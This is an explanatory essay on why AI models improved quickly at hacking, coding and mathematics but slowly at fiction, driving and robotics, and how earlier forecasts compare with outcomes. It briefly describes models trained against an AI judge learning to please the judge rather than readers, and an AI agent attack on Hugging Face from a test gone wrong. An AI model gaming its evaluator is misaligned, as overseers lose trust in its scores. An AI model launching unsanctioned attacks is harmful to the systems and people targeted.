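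In *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, the blogger Beren (2026) suspected that Anthropic had trained Claude Mythos directly on cyberattacks. He argued that a spike in one skill usually comes from targeted training, and that the model had improved enormously in hacking, substantially in coding and less in most other areas. Hacking also suits such training because there is plenty of software to attack and success is far easier to check than to achieve. Beren called his account speculative and had no inside information.

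Carlini and colleagues were in a much better position to know, but the word "explicitly" doesn't rule out security exercises within general coding practice. The uneven gains don't settle the question either, because small improvements at each step of a long attack can add up to a large jump in results. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, so the cause was probably not unique to Anthropic. Both companies could have trained their models to hack, or the models could have improved at hacking because they got better at coding.

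Experimental evidence suggests that skills can transfer between fields. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared kinds of reinforcement learning. Training on mathematics raised the score on HumanEval, a programming test, by 24.4 points, and training on questions from the web raised it by 25.7, though neither set contained much programming. The gap between writing a short program and breaking into a network is much larger than the gaps tested here, so the result makes transfer from coding to hacking plausible but doesn't show how much of it happened.

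### Digital work, data and demand

Musheno, writing for CSIS, argues that hacking advanced early partly because it takes place entirely on computers. Wei similarly argues that progress is faster in the digital world because tasks can be repeated faster there. A developer can copy a simulated network a thousand times and reset it after each attack, but can't do this with a laboratory.

Computer use lagged well behind software development in 2025, even though it is also digital and often easy to check. GPT-5.2-Codex, released in December 2025, scored 38.2% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use. GPT-5.3-Codex, released seven weeks later, scored 64.7%. OpenAI did not explain the jump, but the rapid gain suggests that computer use had lagged partly because developers had given it little attention.

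Another explanation, proposed in *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026), is that progress concentrates where training data and ways of measuring success are plentiful. Programmers have published vast amounts of code, but people seldom write down how they notice a mistake or decide to change their approach.

The researchers asked three leading models to build a web app for practising simple chess endings. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code, with pieces the user could drag, but usually included illegal chess positions. A novice programmer would probably have checked the positions. In a separate session, Claude Code kept making the same kind of mistake despite repeated feedback, although it could have checked its work with chess software already in the app.

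The amount of available data doesn't easily explain progress in self-driving. Carmakers can record huge amounts of driving, yet METR found that AI abilities grew much more slowly in self-driving than in software. Self-driving systems also have to work in the physical world, where failed attempts can kill people, so abundant data may help most when practice is easy and safe.

Commercial demand affects how much effort developers put into each skill. OpenAI released three specialised coding models between November 2025 and February 2026, and its staff used early versions of the third to debug that model's training. AI companies therefore have reason to improve coding both because they can sell it and because it speeds up their own work. Hacking skills also have a legitimate market among cybersecurity defenders.

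Demand can't be the whole explanation, because scores on advanced mathematics have risen faster than those on coding, though far fewer customers need a new proof than a working program. Mathematics attracts developers partly because its results are easy to check. Many everyday questions get less attention. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach describes models that are superb at code but can't sensibly advise someone on whether to walk to a car wash 50 metres away. The person has to drive because the car needs to be there, but few developers would build a training programme around questions like this.

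### Why pictures and fluent prose came early

In a post that MarketNews reproduced, Karpathy also argued that progress on tasks that can't be checked automatically depends on luck with generalisation or on "weaker means like imitation". He listed creative work among the tasks that lag behind. But imitation was enough for AI to produce convincing pictures and fluent paragraphs years before it could hack a company.

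Creative abilities advanced early partly because developers had a vast stock of pictures and prose to use as examples. Small mistakes also matter less in art than in programming. A street scene with one oddly shaped brick can still pass for a photograph, but one wrong character can stop a program from running.

Imitation can also explain why models did well on written biology so early. Textbooks and scientific papers contain many of the answers, and models overtook biologists on AISI's questions in early 2024, before reasoning models appeared. Persuasion probably depends a lot on imitation too, since much of a model's advantage comes from quickly producing facts and arguments. The order in which abilities advanced therefore makes more sense as the result of two kinds of learning. Skills that mainly need examples improved early, and skills that need long chains of correct steps improved much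 faster once models could practise them.

Learning to imitate people trains a model to write what they would probably write next, which is a poor way to learn originality. But this doesn't fully explain why models give such similar answers, because a model that imitated people perfectly would produce unusual ideas as often as they do. Later training on answers that raters like may make the answers more alike, since a safe answer is more likely to please most raters.

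Long works pose a different problem, because a published novel omits the author's abandoned drafts and the reasons for abandoning them. Mineault and colleagues think this missing information about human thought also makes models worse at long tasks in general. Using METR's data, which mostly covers software, they compared the task length at which success falls to 80% with the length at which it falls to 50%. For people, the 50% length was about 25 times the 80% length. For models since GPT-4, it has been only about five times, even though their 50% length grew 240-fold between GPT-4 and Mythos.

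Models make fewer mistakes than they used to, but their success rate still drops faster than people's as tasks get longer. The researchers suggest that people are better at noticing and correcting their own errors. The same weakness in models would matter when writing a novel, though software that tracks the plot might partly make up for it.

### Can a learned judge replace an automatic check?

Developers can now train a second model to judge work that ordinary programs cannot grade. The judge in *Writing-Zero* compares two pieces of writing using principles and scores each from 0 to 10. Training then uses these scores much as it would use software test results. Other researchers use rubrics, which divide quality into criteria such as whether the ending follows from earlier events. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) applies this approach to tasks without automatic checks.

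A model trained on an AI judge's scores risks learning to write what the judge scores highly instead of what readers like. In the study of long stories, an AI judge's scores matched human readers' least on style and creativity. Training hard against that judge could change the model's writing a great deal in ways readers would not consider an improvement.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) tries to improve the judge by training it to recognise expert writing. But once the judge can't distinguish the experts' work from the model's, it can no longer help the model improve. The model might then write convincingly like today's experts but have few ideas of its own.

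A learned judge can still help a model improve at work that a computer can check, at least at some levels of difficulty. In *Where and What to Reward?*, one model practised on chat with a learned judge and never saw a correct answer. It scored 79.2% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 79.8% for a model that had practised mathematics with automatic checks. The first model also gained almost as much on the programming test, but it fell behind on problems from AIME, the American mathematics exam, where it scored 11.7%.

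These results could also mean that almost any good training draws out one general ability. Such an ability seems to explain much of the gain in mathematics and coding, and the correlations between models' scores on different tests also suggest that it exists. It doesn't seem to explain the quality of answers to open questions, because models in this experiment that were almost equally good at checkable tasks scored anywhere from 29.9 to 61.2 on one test of open-ended answers.

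### Do easy tests create the pattern?

As evidence, Wei notes that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that models have solved most of them. He also acknowledges that hard-to-check benchmarks would struggle to become popular. This makes the evidence partly circular, because if researchers mostly build tests where checking is easy, they will mostly see progress there, however quickly other abilities improve.

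Mineault and colleagues found a similar imbalance in the 37 benchmarks that developers used when they launched Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. Only two of the benchmarks clearly tested abilities that AI research has rarely explored, such as adapting to unfamiliar rules or understanding other people's thoughts. An AI model sorted the benchmarks, so some labels may be wrong, although the researchers repeated the sorting 50 times to check whether the results were stable.

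This objection is a good reason to doubt that models are improving faster at coding than at fiction. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that they have improved quickly at hacking, because they have found unknown flaws in real software and broken into a real company. Hand-marked tests also don't show that models have great unnoticed strengths. METR found that models did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole. But this finding is about how good the models were, not how quickly they were improving, so they could still be improving quickly, from a lower level, at work that people judge by hand.

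### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A developer could make three copies of the same model and give each the same amount of extra training. One would practise coding with automatic checks but do no security work, one would practise hacking, and one would write fiction scored by a model trained to judge it. Researchers would then test all three copies on unfamiliar hacking tasks and coding projects. Trained writers who had no part in building the scoring model would compare the copies' stories without knowing which copy wrote each one.

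| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Automatic checks matter most | The fiction copy hardly improves at fiction, despite equal training |
| Hacking comes from coding | The coding copy gets most of the hacking copy's gains |
| Learned judges are good enough | The writers clearly prefer the fiction copy's new stories |
| One general ability drives progress | All three copies improve at everything, whatever they practised |
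| Easy tests create the pattern | Coding's lead shrinks when experts judge the coding projects by hand too |

More than one explanation could be right. *Where and What to Reward?* comes closest to this experiment, but it compared mathematics, programming and general answers, not hacking and fiction. Developers could resolve part of the dispute more easily by publishing how many security tasks they used to train each model, and how well it could hack before and after that training.

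## Did forecasters expect this order?

Forecasters expected only part of this order. They have long thought that movement would be harder to automate than reasoning, and they have mostly been right. Many also expected art and writing to come late, but AI could make convincing pictures years before it could hack into a company's network. Forecasts made since 2023 have the order roughly right, but many of their dates are badly wrong.

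### Early expectations

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but hard or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skill at perception and movement. His explanation was that animals had evolved to see and move well over hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without noticing how hard they are. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and he thought people were not especially good at it.

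Movement still lags, and METR found that self-driving improved much more slowly than software and mathematics. Progress in perception is mixed. Models can describe photographs and transcribe speech, but Bengio and colleagues report that some seemingly simple tasks remain hard for leading systems, including counting the objects in an image and reasoning about physical space.

*The Future of Employment* (2013), by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, covered painting and fiction, which Moravec's observation does not. It estimated how easily computers could take over 702 American occupations. Frey and Osborne labelled 70 of the occupations by hand, with help from machine-learning researchers, and used a statistical model to extend the labels to the rest. The model used nine features of a job that they thought would make it harder to automate, including manual dexterity,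 originality, fine arts and persuasion. It gave writers a 3.8% chance of automation and drivers of heavy trucks a 79% chance.

Frey and Osborne's forecast was wrong about which skills would come first. Image generators and chatbots could produce passable pictures and prose before self-driving software could replace most truck drivers, and AI has since beaten champion debaters at persuasion. But Frey and Osborne were forecasting the automation of whole jobs, perhaps over a decade or two. A model that writes a good 450-word passage does not yet do everything a novelist does, so their estimate for writers may still turn out more accurate than it looks.

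In an April 2022 blog post about OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, Sam Altman wrote that the conventional wisdom a decade earlier was that AI would affect physical work first, then cognitive work, and perhaps one day creative work. It now seemed to be happening in "the opposite order". He was right about image generation and truck driving, but he was describing a change that had already begun. A simple reversal also doesn't fit later events well. Coding and mathematics have advanced enormously since 2022, while the evidence that AI can do original work or write whole novels well is still weak. Altman's 2023 prediction that superhuman persuasion would come before superhuman general intelligence was bolder, because he made it in advance.

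### What AI researchers predicted

Surveys of AI researchers are easier to check because they attach dates to specific tasks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports answers collected in May and June 2016 from 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. For each of 32 milestones, a random group of these researchers, sometimes as few as 24, estimated either the probability of success by given years or the years by which success would reach given probabilities. The survey team turned each person's answers into a curve of probability over time, averaged the curves and found the year when the average reached 50%.

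The researchers' forecasts came in an odd order. They expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker by 2022, two years before they expected AI to write simple, readable Python programs. Anyone who took Moravec seriously would probably have put laundry much later. The researchers expected AI to produce a hit song in 2027 and a bestselling book in 2049, and to succeed in the Putnam, a very hard American university mathematics contest, in 2050.

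The forecast date for the bestseller then moved much earlier. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a median of 2034 from a 2019 survey of 296 researchers. The paper also reanalysed the 2016 answers with its own averaging method, which moved that forecast from 2049 to 2059. The fall from 2059 to 2034, measured in the same way, is too large to attribute to the choice of average.

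The 2023 survey was much larger, with about 250 estimates for each task. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, reported that the forecast date for AI writing bestselling fiction had dropped to about 2030. The survey also added tasks closer to the dangerous capabilities, such as fixing security flaws and fine-tuning a language model (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

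The table compares some of these dates with the evidence from late 2026. Each date is the year by which researchers collectively gave the milestone a 50% chance of being feasible. In the 2023 survey, "feasible" meant that a leading laboratory could achieve the milestone within a year if it chose to.

| Milestone | Survey and predicted date | Late 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2016: 2022 | Open, and late | Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% at controlling a simulated robot, with no comparison to shop workers |
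| Write simple, readable Python programs | 2016: 2024 | Met by 2023 | GPT-4 could do about half of software tasks that take a person 3.5 minutes |
| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2016: 2027 | Open | Most listeners can't identify AI tracks, but they rarely choose to stream them |
| Write a bestselling novel or story | 2016: 2049; 2019: 2034; 2023: about 2030 | Open | Readers liked AI passages of up to 450 words; no good test of whole novels |
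| Match the best entrants in the Putnam | 2016: 2050 | Very probably met | Gold-medal results on the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025; 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 in 2026 |
| Build a website that takes payments, from scratch | 2023: by 2028 | Very probably met | Fable 5.2 built a prototype operating system from an empty folder |
| Find and patch a security flaw in widely used open-source software | 2023: by 2033 | Finding met; patching without human help open | Claude Opus 4.6 found 112 real flaws in Firefox |
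| Do a machine-learning study and write a paper fit for a leading conference | 2023: 2042 | Open | Agents did the engineering in two studies, but the original researchers rejected the results |

The researchers' forecasts were least accurate for mathematics. The Olympiad is a different contest from the Putnam, but systems that do so well on it and on FrontierMath have very probably reached the Putnam milestone, about 25 years earlier than forecast. In 2023 researchers still expected AI to need 22 years before it could routinely prove new theorems worth publishing in top journals. It is also unclear whether AI has reached that milestone, because most claims of new results come from the companies that built the models.

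The wording of the creative milestones makes it hard to tell whether AI has reached them. A song can be good enough for the Top 40 and never chart, because it also needs promotion and fans. The 2023 survey used a stricter test, in which experienced listeners can't tell an AI's song from a new one by a particular artist, such as Taylor Swift. Researchers gave AI at least a 50% chance of passing by 2028. Deezer's survey doesn't show whether AI has passed, because it tested the general public on three rock tracks.

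In the same survey, Grace and colleagues asked people to name a job that would be among the last for AI to take over completely. Computer and mathematical jobs were the largest group, with 91 answers, compared with 39 for arts, design, entertainment, sport and media. Respondents may have been thinking of their own profession, whose difficulties they know best. Their answers are compatible with rapid progress in coding, because AI can take over most of a job's tasks early and the last few only decades later.

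### A forecast that ranked the dangers

None of these surveys compared hacking with help for bioweapons, but the scenario *AI 2027* did. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published it in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, and tracks six abilities: hacking, coding, politics, bioweapons, robotics and forecasting. It does not track painting, music or fiction.

In the story, OpenBrain's model at the start of 2026 solves well-specified coding problems extremely quickly but is bad at long tasks, even simple ones. The exercises that taught it to code also made it a good hacker. It could also substantially help terrorists design a bioweapon, because it has expert knowledge of every field and can search the web.

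The coding forecast was close for early 2026 but too low for the end of the year, when Fable 5.2 kept working on a software project for eight days. Kokotajlo and colleagues also anticipated the link between coding and hacking that OpenAI later reported.

AI 2027 predicted dangerous hacking ability slightly too late. It described a model in early 2027 that was a little worse than the best human hackers, but dangerous because thousands of copies could work in parallel. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face together in July 2026, and by December GPT-6.2 Astra had solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range.

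The scenario may have predicted AI help with bioweapons too early. Models had expert knowledge by 2026, and the companies' precautionary ratings were consistent with the scenario. But the laboratory trial with novices found no significant benefit from mid-2025 models. Kokotajlo and colleagues may still have been right about trained users, whom the trial did not test.

The most striking match is in AI research. In the scenario, OpenBrain's models make its progress on algorithms 50% faster in early 2026 and about twice as fast by the end of the year. In November 2026, Anthropic's central estimate of its own speed-up was 1.88 times. That estimate is uncertain, and it covers all of the company's research progress, not just algorithms. The match also doesn't make the later parts of the scenario reliable, because they depend on an acceleration that has hardly begun.

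### Were they wrong about order or speed?

Forecasters before about 2020 got both the order and the timing wrong. Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to fold laundry first, then write simple programs, and succeed at the Putnam mathematics competition nearly three decades later. Instead, simple programs came first and university-level mathematics soon followed, while there is still no good evidence that a robot can fold laundry as fast as a shop worker. The researchers expected the Putnam to take 34 years, and it seems to have taken about nine.

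Forecasters got the order wrong because their timing errors differed between fields. Mathematics came much sooner than they expected, and laundry came later. If every ability had arrived in half the expected time, the order would have been as they predicted.

The 2023 survey predicted the order better. Researchers put building a website and fine-tuning a model before writing a research paper, and agents are much better at engineering than at research. They also put wiring a new house 17 years away, which allows more for the difficulty of physical work than the laundry forecast did. Their dates look too late for much digital work, and forecast dates did not move steadily earlier as AI improved. In the peer-reviewed version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that, of 18 tasks from the 2016 survey, researchers in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates for 15 and earlier dates for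 three.

The dates also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In 2023, respondents who were asked when machines would have a 50% chance of beating people at every task gave answers that averaged 17 years away, while the answers of those asked for the chance in certain years implied 34. The survey also predicted that machines would be able to do every task by 2047 but every occupation only by 2116, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Each respondent saw only one style of question, and the survey combined both styles for every milestone, so the order of milestones within a survey deserves more trust than any single date.

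Recent forecasts have both overestimated and underestimated the speed of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts. According to its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute concluded soon afterwards that these experts were substantially underestimating progress. Even AISI had not expected a publicly released model to solve Zero Energy in 2026.

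In biology, forecasters expected models to gain expert knowledge later than they did, but they also overestimated how much AI would help people in practice. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk* (2025), the same institute asked experts when AI would match a team of top virologists on SecureBio's virology test. Most expected it after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done it. In the laboratory trial, forecasters expected AI to more than double the novices' success rate, but it produced no measurable increase.

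*Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, from the AI Futures Project, reports that participants in a forecasting exercise for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, but underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. These were unusual forecasters. Epoch AI found that half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and that most of those with AI experience had five years of it or less. Their accuracy on benchmarks over one year is some evidence for their view of the near future, but much weaker evidence for their view of 2030, because scores can rise as predicted while AI improves more slowly at the work the benchmarks represent.

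### What forecasters expect next

**Hacking.** The most specific forecast comes from Peter Haigh of the NCSC, who expects openly released models to match Astra's hacking ability in 2027. If the delay is the four to seven months that AISI measured in mid-2026, an open equivalent of GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September, would arrive between January and April 2027. Haigh's forecast also allows for a longer delay.

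The NCSC's record suggests that AI capabilities are likely to arrive earlier than forecast when they do surprise forecasters. In an assessment of the threat over the following two years, it assumed no significant breakthrough in transformative AI and warned that one could change the outlook for finding and exploiting unknown flaws. According to ISMS.online, it judged in 2025 that a fully automated, advanced attack from start to finish was unlikely before 2027. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face arguably met that description, though it came from a test that went wrong rather than from the criminals and hostile states the agency had in mind.

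In November 2026 the agency made another forecast. It expects nation states to be able to use AI in their cyber operations by 2028, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. This is too broad to be much of a forecast, because Anthropic had already reported such an operation in 2025, which it attributed to a state-sponsored group. A more useful forecast would give a date by which these operations need no human help.

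In biology, experts have given probabilities of harm more often than dates for abilities. In the 2025 biorisk study, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain abilities. One of those abilities was the virology result that most of them had expected after 2030. The fivefold increase is the experts' judgement, made before the laboratory trial gave its disappointing results for novices. Someone who considers both the virology result and the trial would probably choose a figure between 0.3% and 1.5%.

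**AI research.** Forecasts differ by more than a decade. The 2023 survey gave AI an even chance of producing a conference-quality machine-learning paper by 2042, while *AI 2027* describes models that program better than any human in March 2027. *AI 2027* is a scenario rather than an average of many people's guesses, so its dates need not be anyone's best estimate. But Anthropic now expects its coming models to double its pace of research, so the survey's date looks much too late unless choosing research worth doing, the remaining obstacle, proves far harder than the engineering. Bengio and colleagues think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically, and they list AI's contribution to AI research as a possible cause of acceleration.

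**Creative work.** Few recent forecasts cover particular creative milestones, and a 2023 forecast of an AI-written bestseller by about 2030 is still among the most specific. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel considers a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, but it combines prize-worthy novels with cures for cancer and years of research done in days, so experts can't indicate that they expect the novels but not the cures.

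The panel's forecast for general intelligence is indirect evidence about the order. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median date of 2050 among experts questioned in April and May 2026, assuming that general intelligence arrives before 2100. The definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, which includes novelists and composers as well as programmers. The date is therefore a forecast for the last of these occupations in which AI reaches that level. It is compatible with AI overtaking most programmers this decade and the best novelists in the 2040s, or the reverse.
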